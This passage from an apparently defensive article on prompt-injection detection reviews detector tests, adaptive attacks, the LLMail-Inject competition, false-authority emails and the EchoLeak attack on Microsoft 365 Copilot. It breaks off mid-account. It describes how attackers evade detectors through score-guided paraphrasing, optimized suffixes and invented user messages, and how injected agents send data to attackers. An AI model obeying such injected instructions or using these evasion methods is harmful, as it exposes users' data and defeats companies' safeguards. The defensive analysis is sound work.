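The researchers tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreaks made with ten techniques, and on 954 ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks as unfamiliar, with a precision of 96.8%, which implies that it also flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. The threshold was the 99th percentile of the distances in the training data, which would suggest a rate of 1%. The actual rate was probably higher at least partly because the researchers set the threshold on the same prompts that defined the two classes.

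AdaptiveGuard's training included about 17,000 other jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar text, so the jailbreaks in the test were not entirely new to it. Length alone may also have made many of them look unusual, because the safe and unsafe training prompts were all shorter than 100 characters, while some jailbreaking techniques wrap a request in a long story or a piece of code. Most importantly, the test contained no unfamiliar harmless prompts, so it can't show how often the detector would flag a harmless question in Zulu or a genuine piece of encoded data.

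### When normal mail changes

Harmless mail can suddenly become unusual when the company gains a supplier, opens an office abroad or reaches the end of its tax year. The p-values are then too small, and false alarms increase. The company can watch for this by counting the segments with a p-value of 0.05 or less. About 50 of every 1,000 normal segments should have one. If 200 do, something has changed, but the cause could be either a new invoice template or a wave of attacks.

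Lee and colleagues make a similar point about how companies collect reference data. If the harmless prompts come from a selected group of people, they may differ from those of ordinary users, and the guarantee on false alarms no longer holds. When the company knows how the mix has changed, it can correct for this by giving each reference segment a weight *w*ᵢ that reflects how much more common that type of text is now:

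*p* = (*w* + sum of *w*ᵢ over reference segments with *s*ᵢ ≥ *s*) / (*w* + sum of all *w*ᵢ)

where *w* is the weight of the new segment. Suppose 99 of the 999 reference segments come from contracts, and contract passages have become three times as common relative to other mail. Contract passages get a weight of 3 and everything else gets 1. If the new segment is from a contract and the four reference segments that score at least as high are too, then *p* = (3 + 12) / (3 + 297 + 900) = 0.0125. Without the weights it would be 0.005. The correction can't help with a kind of document that is missing from the reference set, because there is nothing to give more weight to.

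The company can also regularly replace old reference segments with recent ones, but new mail may contain attacks. With a nearest-neighbor score, a single stored copy of the supplier's fourth paragraph would make later copies look completely normal. A score fitted on clean data is less sensitive, but copies of an attack in the reference set still raise the p-value of later copies. If five of the 999 reference segments are copies of an attack, another copy has a p-value of at least 0.006, so a threshold of 0.005 misses it.

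Ganguly and colleagues tested a severe version of this problem. They treated a dataset's preferred chatbot responses as safe and its rejected ones as harmful, although even the preferred responses contained extensive profanity. No method did much better than chance. Contamination of the safe data was one difficulty, and another was that the paired responses sometimes differed by only a word.

Automatic updates can also cause the opposite error, making the system block new kinds of legitimate business. When AdaptiveGuard flags an unfamiliar prompt, it retrains itself on that prompt. In the experiments, it needed a median of only two updates to reach its best performance on a new jailbreaking technique, but every prompt used for these updates was a real jailbreak. In a working application, many flagged prompts would be harmless, and the system could learn to treat them as attacks.

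Signatures and classifiers can remove known attacks from the reference data. But an attack that nobody recognized when it arrived would remain, and the detector would treat later copies as normal mail. A company should therefore check unfamiliar segments before adding them to either the harmless or the attack examples.

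## Attackers who adjust to the detector

A real attacker can see how one attempt turned out and change the next. A fixed test set doesn't test for this, because its attacks stay the same however the detector responds. Shire and Kim, for example, assumed an attacker who gets no feedback from the detector and never revises an attack. With BrowseSafe-Guard in place, Chen and colleagues' original injections succeeded on 1.4% of tasks, but revised versions succeeded on 84%.

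A persistent attacker needs only one success. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of evading the detector and working, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. Real attempts aren't independent, since similar versions tend to fail together, but an attacker who learns from failures can also raise the chance that the next attempt works. *CoER* (2026) tested this against an agent rather than a detector, giving a model trained to attack agents up to three attempts at each of 1,187 tasks. The model succeeded on 38.8% of tasks when it had a record of its earlier attempts and the agent's behavior, and on 29.6% when it didn't.

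### What the attacker knows about the detector

| The attacker has | What the attacker can do | What the detector has to withstand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No information | Reuse attacks that worked elsewhere | Attacks written for other systems |
| Yes-or-no answers | Keep trying until a version passes | Every version the attacker has time to send |
| Scores | See which blocked version came closest, and improve it | A guided search |
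| The detector's weights | Calculate which changes lower the score most | A guided search with unlimited private attempts |

An attacker who doesn't see the detector's verdicts can still tell when an attack has worked. If the payment records arrive at the outside address, the supplier's email got past the detector. If nothing arrives, the attacker can't tell whether the detector blocked the email or the assistant ignored it, so this test is less useful than a verdict.

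Scores help an attacker even more than verdicts do. If two versions of an attack score 0.95 and 0.60 against a threshold of 0.5, the detector blocks both, but the attacker can see that the second is closer to passing and work on that one.

An attacker who has a detector's weights can test attacks on it privately, so the company receives only the finished attack. Anyone can download ProtectAI v2, PIGuard or Prompt Guard 2, so a company that uses one of them unmodified should assume that attackers can test against it. Commercial products carry a similar risk. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI tools for examining seized devices, points out that a vendor ships the same instructions to every customer. An attacker who guesses which product a company uses can study a copy of it.

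*Confidently Wrong* tests a simple attack that uses the detector's scores. A language model wrote four paraphrases of each of 91 injections, and the software kept the one the detector scored lowest. It then ran the chosen paraphrases on a small open model to see whether they still worked.

| | Prompt Guard 2 | ProtectAI v2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original attacks missed | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Paraphrased attacks missed | 98.9% | 86.8% |
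| Original attacks that worked on the model | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased attacks that worked on the model | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| Paraphrased attacks that evaded the detector and worked | 15.4% | 16.5% |

Paraphrased attacks evaded the detector easily but were less effective. In the same study, attacks that the detector missed worked about as often as those it caught, so roughly 23% of the originals should already have evaded Prompt Guard 2 and worked (0.593 × 0.385). Paraphrasing every attack therefore probably left the attacker worse off. A sensible attacker would paraphrase only the attacks that were caught, and would choose paraphrases that both scored low on the detector and still worked. The experiment did neither, so it understates what an attacker with access to the detector's scores could achieve.

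Evading detection also weakened some attacks more than others. All 13 instructions to replace words with emoji originally worked, and nine of the paraphrases chosen for ProtectAI v2 both evaded it and worked.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They used a competition among human attackers and three automated methods. One calculates how small changes to the text affect the model, another trains a model to write better attacks, and the third repeatedly revises the most promising attacks. The researchers tuned these methods to each defense. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the developers had reported success rates near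 zero.

Four of the defenses were detectors of the kind a company would put in front of its model. The automated search received the detector's verdict and score. To succeed, an attack had to evade the detector and also work on the model behind it. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against detectors from ProtectAI, Meta and Google, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. PIGuard may have done better partly because it flags so much, since it raised false alarms on 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results in Liu's study. Many of the successful attacks resembled routine workplace notes, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also stop a lot of ordinary mail.

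MELON, another of the 12 defenses, runs an agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarize the same material. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the material and not from the user. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about this method and 95% with full knowledge of it.

Nasr and colleagues also got past DataSentinel, without using the flaw that Choudhary and colleagues had found in known-answer detection. Their attack redefined the application's task instead of replacing it. The application then did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defense.

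On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together solved every case. This compares one program with a group of people, so a single expert might not always succeed.

These figures don't measure the share of everyday attacks that a detector would miss. Someone who emails the accounts-payable assistant normally can't see a score or make hundreds of attempts unnoticed. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. But their results show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test is not evidence that a determined attacker would fail. Even a failed adaptive attack is only weak evidence of security, because a better one might succeed.

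### The LLMail-Inject competition

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a competition that gave attackers less information. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts to attack a simulated email assistant. Each attempt was an email that the assistant might retrieve when its user asked for a summary or an answer. To succeed, the email had to make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. The competition had four levels, and at level 4 the message had to include a profit forecast from another email.

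The assistant ran on one of two models, Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini, with one of five defenses:

- Prompt Shield, a text classifier from Microsoft
- TaskTracker, a probe that compares the model's activations before and after it processes outside text
- a model judge
- spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart but doesn't detect anything
- all of these together

The organizers set the detectors' false-positive rates below 5% on their own test emails. Participants knew in general terms how each defense worked. After every attempt, they learned which steps it had completed, such as evading the detector or calling the email tool, but they couldn't see the assistant's response. The organizers didn't penalize failed attempts.

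In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 attempts (less than 1%) succeeded. That figure makes the assistant look safer than it was, because it includes every failed draft. The organizers therefore also measured the share of teams that eventually succeeded and how many attempts they needed.

| Defense | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success | Recall on collected attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
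| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% |
| Model judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All together | 16.6% | – | – |

The first column covers level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, and the second averages over all levels. For the third, Abdelnabi and colleagues reran the detectors on 25,323 attacks from the first phase that had made the assistant call its email tool.

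The judge caught 99.4% of those attacks, yet almost a third of the teams that tried to beat it at level 4 with GPT-4o-mini succeeded. Most of the collected attacks targeted other defenses, and a team could keep revising until it found one of the few emails that the judge missed. The average of 506 attempts leaves out teams that never succeeded, and the number varied enormously between teams, so the average doesn't show how many attempts a company can safely allow.

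The competition also provides evidence that evading a detector weakens an attack. Of the emails a detector flagged, 19% would have made the assistant call its tool, compared with 4% of unflagged emails. Some of this gap may come from the parts of the competition that used only spotlighting, which flags nothing but makes tool calls less likely.

For the second phase, the organizers strengthened the defenses and added a blocklist of first-phase attacks. They used a conformal method to set its thresholds so that it would also catch paraphrases. Nobody got past the full set of defenses on GPT-4o-mini. But the organizers changed several defenses at once and received only a quarter as many attempts, so it's unclear why none succeeded.

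Recall on the new attacks was lower than in the first phase for the original text classifier (42.5%, down from 60.4%) and the judge (96.5%, down from 99.4%), but higher for the original TaskTracker (89.6%, up from 76.1%). A company that had tested its text classifier only on the first phase would have overestimated the classifier's recall in the second.

Without revision, the attacks also succeeded 22.8% of the time on GPT-5, a much stronger model released after the competition.

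### An attack optimized against one of two detectors

Combining defenses helped in LLMail-Inject, but Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors. An experiment in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (September 2026) suggests one reason for the difference. Wen, Liu and colleagues trained a probe on the activations in one layer of a small open model, Qwen3-4B. On fixed tests, the probe caught every attack that used any of five common disguises, such as swapped letters or invisible characters.

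They then gave an attacker full access to the probe. A program searched for a string that, when added to an injection, lowered the probe's score while the model still obeyed the injection. They ran the same attacks on ProtectAI v1, a text classifier the program had not tried to evade. The table gives recall at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Ordinary injections | Injections optimized against the probe |
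| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | 100% | 47.5% |
| Text classifier | 62.5% | 60.0% |

The attack cut the probe's recall by more than half but barely affected the classifier. An attack that evades one detector may therefore not evade another that uses different evidence, so a second detector can help against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

Wen and colleagues don't report how many optimized attacks got past both detectors, so the experiment doesn't show how well the two would work together. If the application raised an alarm whenever either detector did, its recall on these attacks could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, or 79% if the detectors' misses were independent. Its false-positive rate could be as high as 10%.

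More importantly, the program tried to evade only the probe. An attacker who knew about both detectors could look for text that lowers both scores. This is harder, but Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that it is often possible. The test may also have been small. All four recall figures are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a sample of 40 attacks. With a sample of that size, the classifier would have missed only one more attack than before.

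### False claims with no instruction to detect

The attacks described so far contain an instruction, openly or in disguise. An attacker can instead state something false and wait for the assistant to rely on it. The supplier's email might announce new bank details. If the clerk asks the assistant to update the supplier's record, the company's next payment could go to the attacker.

Breitinger and colleagues study this problem in criminal investigations, where the suspect controls everything on a seized device and the examiner has to go through it. They distinguish planting a claim that the model accepts as true from planting an instruction that it follows. DataSentinel flags text that diverts a model from a test task, so a false claim that doesn't do this gets past it. The distinction isn't always clear. A person would read a note that a file has been verified as irrelevant as a claim to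 check, but a model may treat it as an order to skip the file.

In one demonstration, the researchers put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a disk image, along with a note, presented as the output of image-classification software, that identified the animals as triceratops. When the examiner asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, the model answered no and cited the note. The forensic software had passed files to the model only as text, so the model couldn't see the photographs. When the researchers gave it a tool for viewing images, it pointed out that the note contradicted the photographs. This fix worked on one of the two models they tried.

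The demonstration doesn't isolate the effect of a false claim, because the note also contained an instruction to disregard the earlier label. It was a single run on a small model, and the answer mentioned the note, which would alert a careful examiner. False claims also don't always work. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Thornton in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models.

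*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested detectors on false claims of authority. It used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair claimed that the assistant already had permission to act, and the other had a neutral clause instead. The area under the ROC curve was 0.43 for PromptGuard and 0.59 for Prompt Guard 2, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

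This is a demanding test, because nothing in an email shows whether the user gave permission. The claims also had little effect by themselves. When the user had asked only for a summary, an assistant built on Llama 3.3 sent an unauthorized email in 54.0% of cases with the claim and 49.8% without it.

Better-written claims were far more effective. An attacking model that knew the assistant's instructions wrote emails for 150 scenarios and revised them after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most common strategy was to invent an earlier message from the user. The attacker's first email worked 61.4% of the time, so revision explains only part of the increase. The assistant used Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the same emails also worked on three other models between 63% and 93% of the time.

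### The comparison with detecting lies

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) concludes from such attacks that, for a filter between an agent and the outside world, spotting a well-developed injection becomes "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting the damage a deceived agent can do. In December 2025, the company had already compared injections to scams and said the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

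Suppose two emails announce new bank details in identical words, and only one is genuine. A detector that examines only the text must give both the same score. If it flags 90% of false announcements of this kind, it also flags 90% of the genuine ones.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the same argument about agents. If an agent has the same evidence whether a claim is true or false, it must act on the claim with the same probability *p* in both cases. It then acts on a false claim with probability *p* and fails to act on a true one with probability 1 − *p*. Reducing one error rate increases the other by the same amount, however capable the model is.

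The proof applies only when the agent can't tell the situations apart, and the paper doesn't claim that such situations always exist. The company can look for more evidence, for example by having a clerk call the supplier on a number already on file or having the application check an alleged approval against the company's records. Each check covers only certain claims, but only a few claims matter most to a payments department.

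The comparison with lies fits the bank details better than it fits many actual injections. OpenAI's example, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that worked half the time in testing, contains a false claim that the assistant has authorization, but it also contains instructions to find an employee's details and submit them elsewhere. A detector might recognize instructions to send out personal data even if it can't tell whether the authorization is real. OpenAI reports that filters usually miss such attacks but gives no figures.

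### What detection still costs the attacker

A detector that attackers can beat may still be worth running if it makes attacks slower, weaker or more visible. In LLMail-Inject, the defenses stopped about 21,400 emails that would otherwise have completed the task, and about 3,000 got through. Successful teams needed nearly six times as many attempts against the judge as against the text classifier. Evading detection also weakened the paraphrased attacks in *Confidently Wrong* and some of the attacks designed to beat PromptLocate.

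Blocked attempts also leave evidence, so an attacker who sends hundreds of versions to a live mailbox gives the company hundreds of chances to notice and block them. Participants in LLMail-Inject faced no such risk, so the competition's results probably underestimate how much a monitored detector would deter real attackers.

These benefits largely disappear when the attacker has a copy of the detector. The attacker can then test attempts on their own computer, at little expense and without raising alarms, and the company may receive only the version that works. A company can make this harder by keeping scores private and by training or adjusting its detector on its own data, although attacks developed on a similar detector may still work against it.

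A detector is worth running against attacks that contain instructions, especially if attackers have to experiment on the live system. The case for using one against false claims is much weaker, because a plausible lie may pass on the first attempt and leave nothing unusual in the log. The accounts-payable department has reason to scan the supplier's email for commands, but it should confirm new bank details by phone even if the detector gives the email a score of zero.

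## Combining detectors and acting on an alarm

Attacks are rare in most business traffic, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. This limits how a company can reasonably respond to an alarm and is one of the main reasons to combine detectors.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an application handles 100,000 requests a day, 10 of which contain an attack. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 9 of the attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it still raises about 100 false alarms, or about 11 for every true one.

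Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are attacks, which is the detector's precision. If π is the share of requests that are attacks, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

P(attack | alarm) = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

In this example, precision is 0.9% at a false-positive rate of 1% and 8.3% at 0.1%. Perfect recall would raise precision at the higher rate only to 1.0%, so precision depends far more on the false-positive rate than on recall. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take 84 hours a day at the higher rate and about nine at the lower.

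Published tests rarely show this problem because attacks are common in them. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, tested their company's detector on a collection in which 41% of the injection examples were attacks. The detector in the example above would have 98% precision on that collection.

False-positive rates on real mail can also be well above 1%. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the LLMail-Inject detectors on 1,000 Enron work emails. The model judge flagged 5.0% of them, and two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7%. At 5%, the company would get 5,000 false alarms a day. The text classifier flagged none, but its true false-positive rate could be about 0.3%, or 300 false alarms a day.

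### How common injections are

The figure of 10 attacks in 100,000 requests is an assumption, and few measurements of the real rate exist. For one of them, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 resumes from hireEZ, a recruiting software company. About 1% contained text hidden from human readers that was meant to influence the screening software. More than 90% of these injections were keywords, such as extra skills, with no instruction, so fewer than about one resume in 1,000 contained hidden instructions. Job applicants have an obvious reason to try this, so the rate for supplier mail could be quite different.

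Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses in the Common Crawl web archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as injections, on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. The other matches, more than half of the total, were harmless text such as tutorials about prompt injection. Many of the confirmed injections came from site owners who wanted to keep AI systems away from their content or identify automated visitors.

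Google scanned several versions of the same archive and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the number of pages, so the increase could have started from a very low level. The few attempts to steal data were simple, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

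Both web studies started by searching for known phrases, so they can't show how common new attacks are. The table shows how much the precision of a detector with 90% recall depends on that rate.

| Share of texts that are attacks | Example | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Resumes with any hidden injection | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | Upper estimate for resumes with hidden instructions | 8% | 47% |
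| 0.01% | The assumed 10 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 8% |
| 0.0008% | Web pages with known phrases | 0.07% | 0.7% |

### Two ways to combine detectors

In a parallel combination, the application raises an alarm if either detector flags the text. In a serial combination, the first detector checks all text and the second checks only what the first flagged, so the application raises an alarm only if both flag the text.

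Suppose the company has two detectors, each with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. The table gives the expected results for the same 100,000 requests.

| Rule | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One detector | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Either flags (parallel) | 9.9 | 1,990 | 0.5% |
| Both flag (serial) | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |

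The serial rule misses about one more attack a day than a single detector but removes 99% of the false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026) explains this with the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-positive rate. Each detector has a ratio of 90. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply, so alarms from both raise the odds of an attack by a factor of 8,100.

Errors often aren't independent, and this can remove most of the benefit. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that two safeguards fail on the same input. If they fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then

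P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The formula applies to false alarms as well as missed attacks. If each detector has a false-positive rate of 1%, a correlation of 0.1 between their false alarms raises the number of shared false alarms from 10 a day to about 109, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 505. In the parallel combination, a correlation of 0.5 between misses would reduce recall from 99% to 94.5%.

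Such correlations are easy to create by accident. Two classifiers trained on the same public attacks may both flag an email that asks the clerk to disregard an earlier invoice. *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same model, or to models from the same family, tend to fail on the same inputs.

### Measured gains from combining detectors

*WAInjectBench* (2025) tested five detectors on text that web agents might read. PromptArmor, which uses GPT-4o to classify the text, had the highest average recall. The table compares PromptArmor with DataSentinel and with two combinations of all five detectors.

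| Rule | Average recall | Average false-positive rate | Recall on emails and messages | False-positive rate on emails and messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PromptArmor alone | 27.7% | 0.1% | 54.8% | 0.0% |
| DataSentinel alone | 18.2% | 1.1% | 38.7% | 3.5% |
| Any of the five flags | 30.8% | 1.7% | 71.0% | 3.5% |
| At least three flag | 5.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On average, the parallel rule raised recall by three percentage points and increased false alarms about fifteenfold. The combined false-positive rate was nearly the sum of the five detectors' individual rates, so they were mostly flagging different harmless texts, but they mostly caught the same attacks. The detectors complemented each other better on emails and messages, although the percentages there are consistent with a sample of only 31 attacks.

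The majority rule did badly partly because two of the five detectors caught nothing, so a majority required all of the other three to flag an attack. A company shouldn't give a weak detector an equal vote just to have more detectors.

Combining detectors may help more when they use different evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of defenses against jailbreaks, took a weighted average of detectors' scores. Pairing a text classifier with a probe of the model's activations helped more than pairing two text classifiers, and the probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's. But using different evidence doesn't guarantee high recall, as the combined engine in *Beyond Pattern Matching* caught only 22 of 30 reworded injections.

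Alotaibi and Ahmed also show why a company should test its safeguards in combination. They optimized a separate attack against each of seven jailbreak safeguards around a small open model. The safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests, but this overlap was no clearer than the overlap between two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. The difficulty of the requests explained much of it. With the safeguards running together, the system refused 83% of the harmless prompts in a test of unnecessary refusals, although measurements of the individual safeguards had suggested 60%.

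### Putting the cheap check first

Running a slow detector on every segment can be expensive. *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a study of uncertainty in model answers, gives the average cost of running detectors in sequence:

cost = *c*₁ + β₁*c*₂ + β₁β₂*c*₃ + …

Here *c*ᵢ is the time detector *i* takes to check a text, and βᵢ is the share of texts it passes to the next detector. Suppose a classifier takes 20 milliseconds and a model judge takes 1,500. If the judge checks only the 1% of texts that the classifier flags, the average time per text is 20 + 0.01 × 1,500 = 35 milliseconds.

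The saving disappears if the company wants the judge to catch attacks that the classifier missed, because the judge has to check the 99% of requests that the classifier did not flag. The average wait rises to about 1,505 milliseconds. Running both at once would reduce the wait to 1,500 milliseconds but would not reduce the cost. The company could instead use the judge only where an attack could do serious harm, such as when the assistant is about to send email.

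Zhang and colleagues screened resumes with a check that takes little compute, followed by a language model. The check looks for text in a PDF that a person could not see, for example because the font is smaller than 4 points or the color nearly matches the background. The model then classifies only those passages, as hidden on purpose or not. This could help a finance department that receives invoices as PDFs. It would not help with the supplier's fourth paragraph, which is visible, because text that passes the first check never reaches the model.

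In any serial combination, a judge can't correct the classifier's confident misses. *Confidently Wrong* found that such missed attacks worked about as often as the ones the detectors caught.

### Three filters on a simulated email assistant

In *AttackEval*, Wang (2026) tested the effect of adding filters one after another. Wang wrote 25 attacks of each of ten kinds and ran them against a simulated email assistant. The first version had a keyword filter. The second added patterns for structure, such as role-play phrases and text that looks encoded. The third added an intent check, which looks for tasks unrelated to email and for manipulative language. The table shows the share of attacks that got through, with averages calculated from the published results.

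| Kind of attack | Keywords | With structure | With structure and intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disguised or encoded text | 84% | 72% | 76% |
| Command split into pieces | 64% | 52% | 52% |
| Flattery or promised rewards | 64% | 52% | 48% |
| Emotional appeals | 56% | 56% | 44% |
| Command to ignore earlier instructions | 36% | 24% | 24% |
| New role for the model | 68% | 28% | 12% |
| Average of all ten kinds | 56% | 43% | 36% |

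Each filter helped overall, but less than the one before it. The intent check helped against role-play but not against split commands. It might also miss the supplier's fourth paragraph, because sending payment records by email is an email task.

The reported success rate of disguised attacks rose from 72% to 76% after another filter was added. That can't be right if every version keeps the earlier filters, because an extra filter can't let more attacks through. Wang attributes the rise to the intent check's inability to read encoded text, but that would explain only a lack of improvement. With 25 attacks of each kind, the difference is a single attack, so it hardly affects the averages.

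The study has two larger limitations. It counts any attack that passes the filters as successful, whether or not a model would obey it. Wang also did not report how often the filters flag harmless email, so it's unclear whether the gains outweigh the false alarms.

Wang calculated, rather than measured, a 97.6% success rate for attacks that combine disguised text with an emotional appeal. The formula assumes that the combination succeeds if either part would have succeeded alone, which gives 87%, and then adds a bonus. But a filter can flag a text for either feature. If the attack had to get past the filters on both counts independently, it would succeed only 0.76 × 0.44 = 33% of the time.

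### Choosing what to do after an alarm

An alarm doesn't have to block anything. The table shows what six actions would do if the detector flagged the fourth paragraph of the supplier's email while the assistant was preparing a summary.

| Action | Effect on the attack | Cost if the alarm is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log the alarm | None, but the company can investigate later | Almost nothing |
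| Remove the segment | The model never reads the command | The summary omits a genuine paragraph |
| Withdraw tool access | The model reads the command but can't send email | The clerk has to send any email by hand |
| Ask the user | The clerk can refuse to send the records | An interruption |
| Hold for review | An analyst checks the email before the assistant reads it | A delay and the analyst's time |
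| Block the request | The assistant doesn't process the email | The clerk has to read the email without help |

If *p* is the probability that the alarm is correct, *L* is the harm that the action would prevent and *c* is the cost of taking it by mistake, the action is worthwhile on average when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*

With 1,000 false alarms for 9 true ones, *L* has to be at least 111 times *c*. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the minimum falls to 11 times *c*. A detector can therefore be too inaccurate to justify blocking but accurate enough to justify a less disruptive action.

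The clerk asked only for a summary, so the company could withdraw the email tool a thousand times a day without much disruption. The tool has to stay unavailable for as long as the suspicious paragraph remains in the conversation, because later requests include that paragraph too. Withdrawing the tool wouldn't stop an injection that changes the invoice total in the summary, but removing the segment would.

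If the clerk does need to send email, the application can ask for confirmation first. It should show the recipient and attachments from the tool call, because the injection may have influenced the assistant's description of them. Clerks who are asked constantly will probably start approving requests without reading them, so the application should ask only about actions that could do real harm.

An "unknown" segment calls for a mild response because most unfamiliar text is harmless, like the notice about a new customs form, and blocking it would stop far more legitimate messages than attacks. The application can let the assistant summarize the notice while withdrawing any tool that sends or changes data, and log the segment for an analyst to check. If a segment is mostly encoded characters, the clerk is unlikely to need it in a summary, so the application can leave it out and tell the clerk.

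### A deployed score and its thresholds

Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes a commercial detector that lets customers choose among several of these actions. It scores each prompt from 1 to 99. Scores below 20 indicate a high likelihood of injection, and scores from 20 to 49 indicate a moderate one. Customers write their own rules, such as blocking prompts that score below 20 and challenging others that score below 40. A challenge slows the sender down without blocking them.

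Cloudflare recommends that a company start with a rule that logs prompts scoring below 40 without blocking them. The company then reviews the logged prompts, lowers the threshold if too many are harmless, and raises it if attacks are getting through. Once it is confident in the threshold, it changes the action to blocking. The log doesn't include attacks that scored 40 or higher, so the company also has to check a sample of prompts in that range.

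A rule can also require a second signal, such as a score indicating that the sender is probably a bot. Cloudflare says this serial combination of different kinds of evidence reduces false positives. But these rules apply to requests arriving at the company's application, so they could examine the clerk's message but not an email the assistant later fetches from the mailbox. The documentation gives no recall or false-positive rate for any threshold.

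### From a new attack to an updated detector

Logged alarms and reports from users eventually reveal attacks that the detector missed. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe how Cisco turns such discoveries into updates. Every night, its software collects new research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports. It gives each one a priority score from 0 to 5:

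*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3

*T* measures the priority of the attack technique, *M* that of the models or applications affected, *S* the credibility of the source, and *E* how easy it is to carry out the attack and to write a defense against it. If *T* = 4, *M* = 3, *S* = 2 and *E* = 5, the priority is 10 / 3 ≈ 3.3.

High-priority items go into a queue for human analysts. A language model drafts a report on the attack, and an analyst checks it against the original source and decides whether a signature would help. If so, the analyst writes the signature as a rule in YARA, a pattern language that security teams developed for identifying malware.

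Cisco then runs the new rule on all the prompts in its database and examines every change in what the detector flags. Next, it tests the complete detector with the new rule in a staging environment. Finally, it releases the rule to customers gradually and keeps earlier versions available in case something goes wrong.

Retraining a model takes longer. Developers use software to generate training examples that apply the new technique to many different goals, then retrain the classifier. They compare the new version with the old one on stored prompts, run it in shadow mode, where it scores real traffic but doesn't block anything, and then move customers to it gradually. The release process takes days to weeks because retraining can change the scores of texts unrelated to the new attack. A signature's effects are much easier to predict, so it can provide protection in the meantime.

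Swanda and colleagues point out that the error rate of the labels on harmless prompts has to be lower than the false-positive rate the company wants. If 1 in 500 harmless prompts is wrongly labeled an attack, for instance, the company can't tell whether a detector meets a target of 1 in 1,000.

They give no figures for how many attacks the system catches or how quickly a signature reaches customers, so their claim that production use has validated it is hard to assess. Fast signatures may help against copied attacks, since 54 templates accounted for 95% of the confirmed injections in the web study by Khodayari and colleagues. But a search for known phrases tends to find repetitive attacks, and a signature does little against an attacker who rewrites the text after each update. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) similarly describes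 the problem as one that a company can't solve once and for all.

### EchoLeak: what happened after the detector failed

EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how other controls can matter when a detector misses an injection. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and documents. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the account of Aim Labs, the research group that discovered the flaw.

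The attacker only needed to email an employee. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email because the instructions in it appeared to address the employee. The email covered many workplace topics, so Copilot was likely to retrieve it when the employee later asked about one of them. The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information available to it and put that information in a web address belonging to the attacker.

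Two more controls stood between the model's answer and the attacker:

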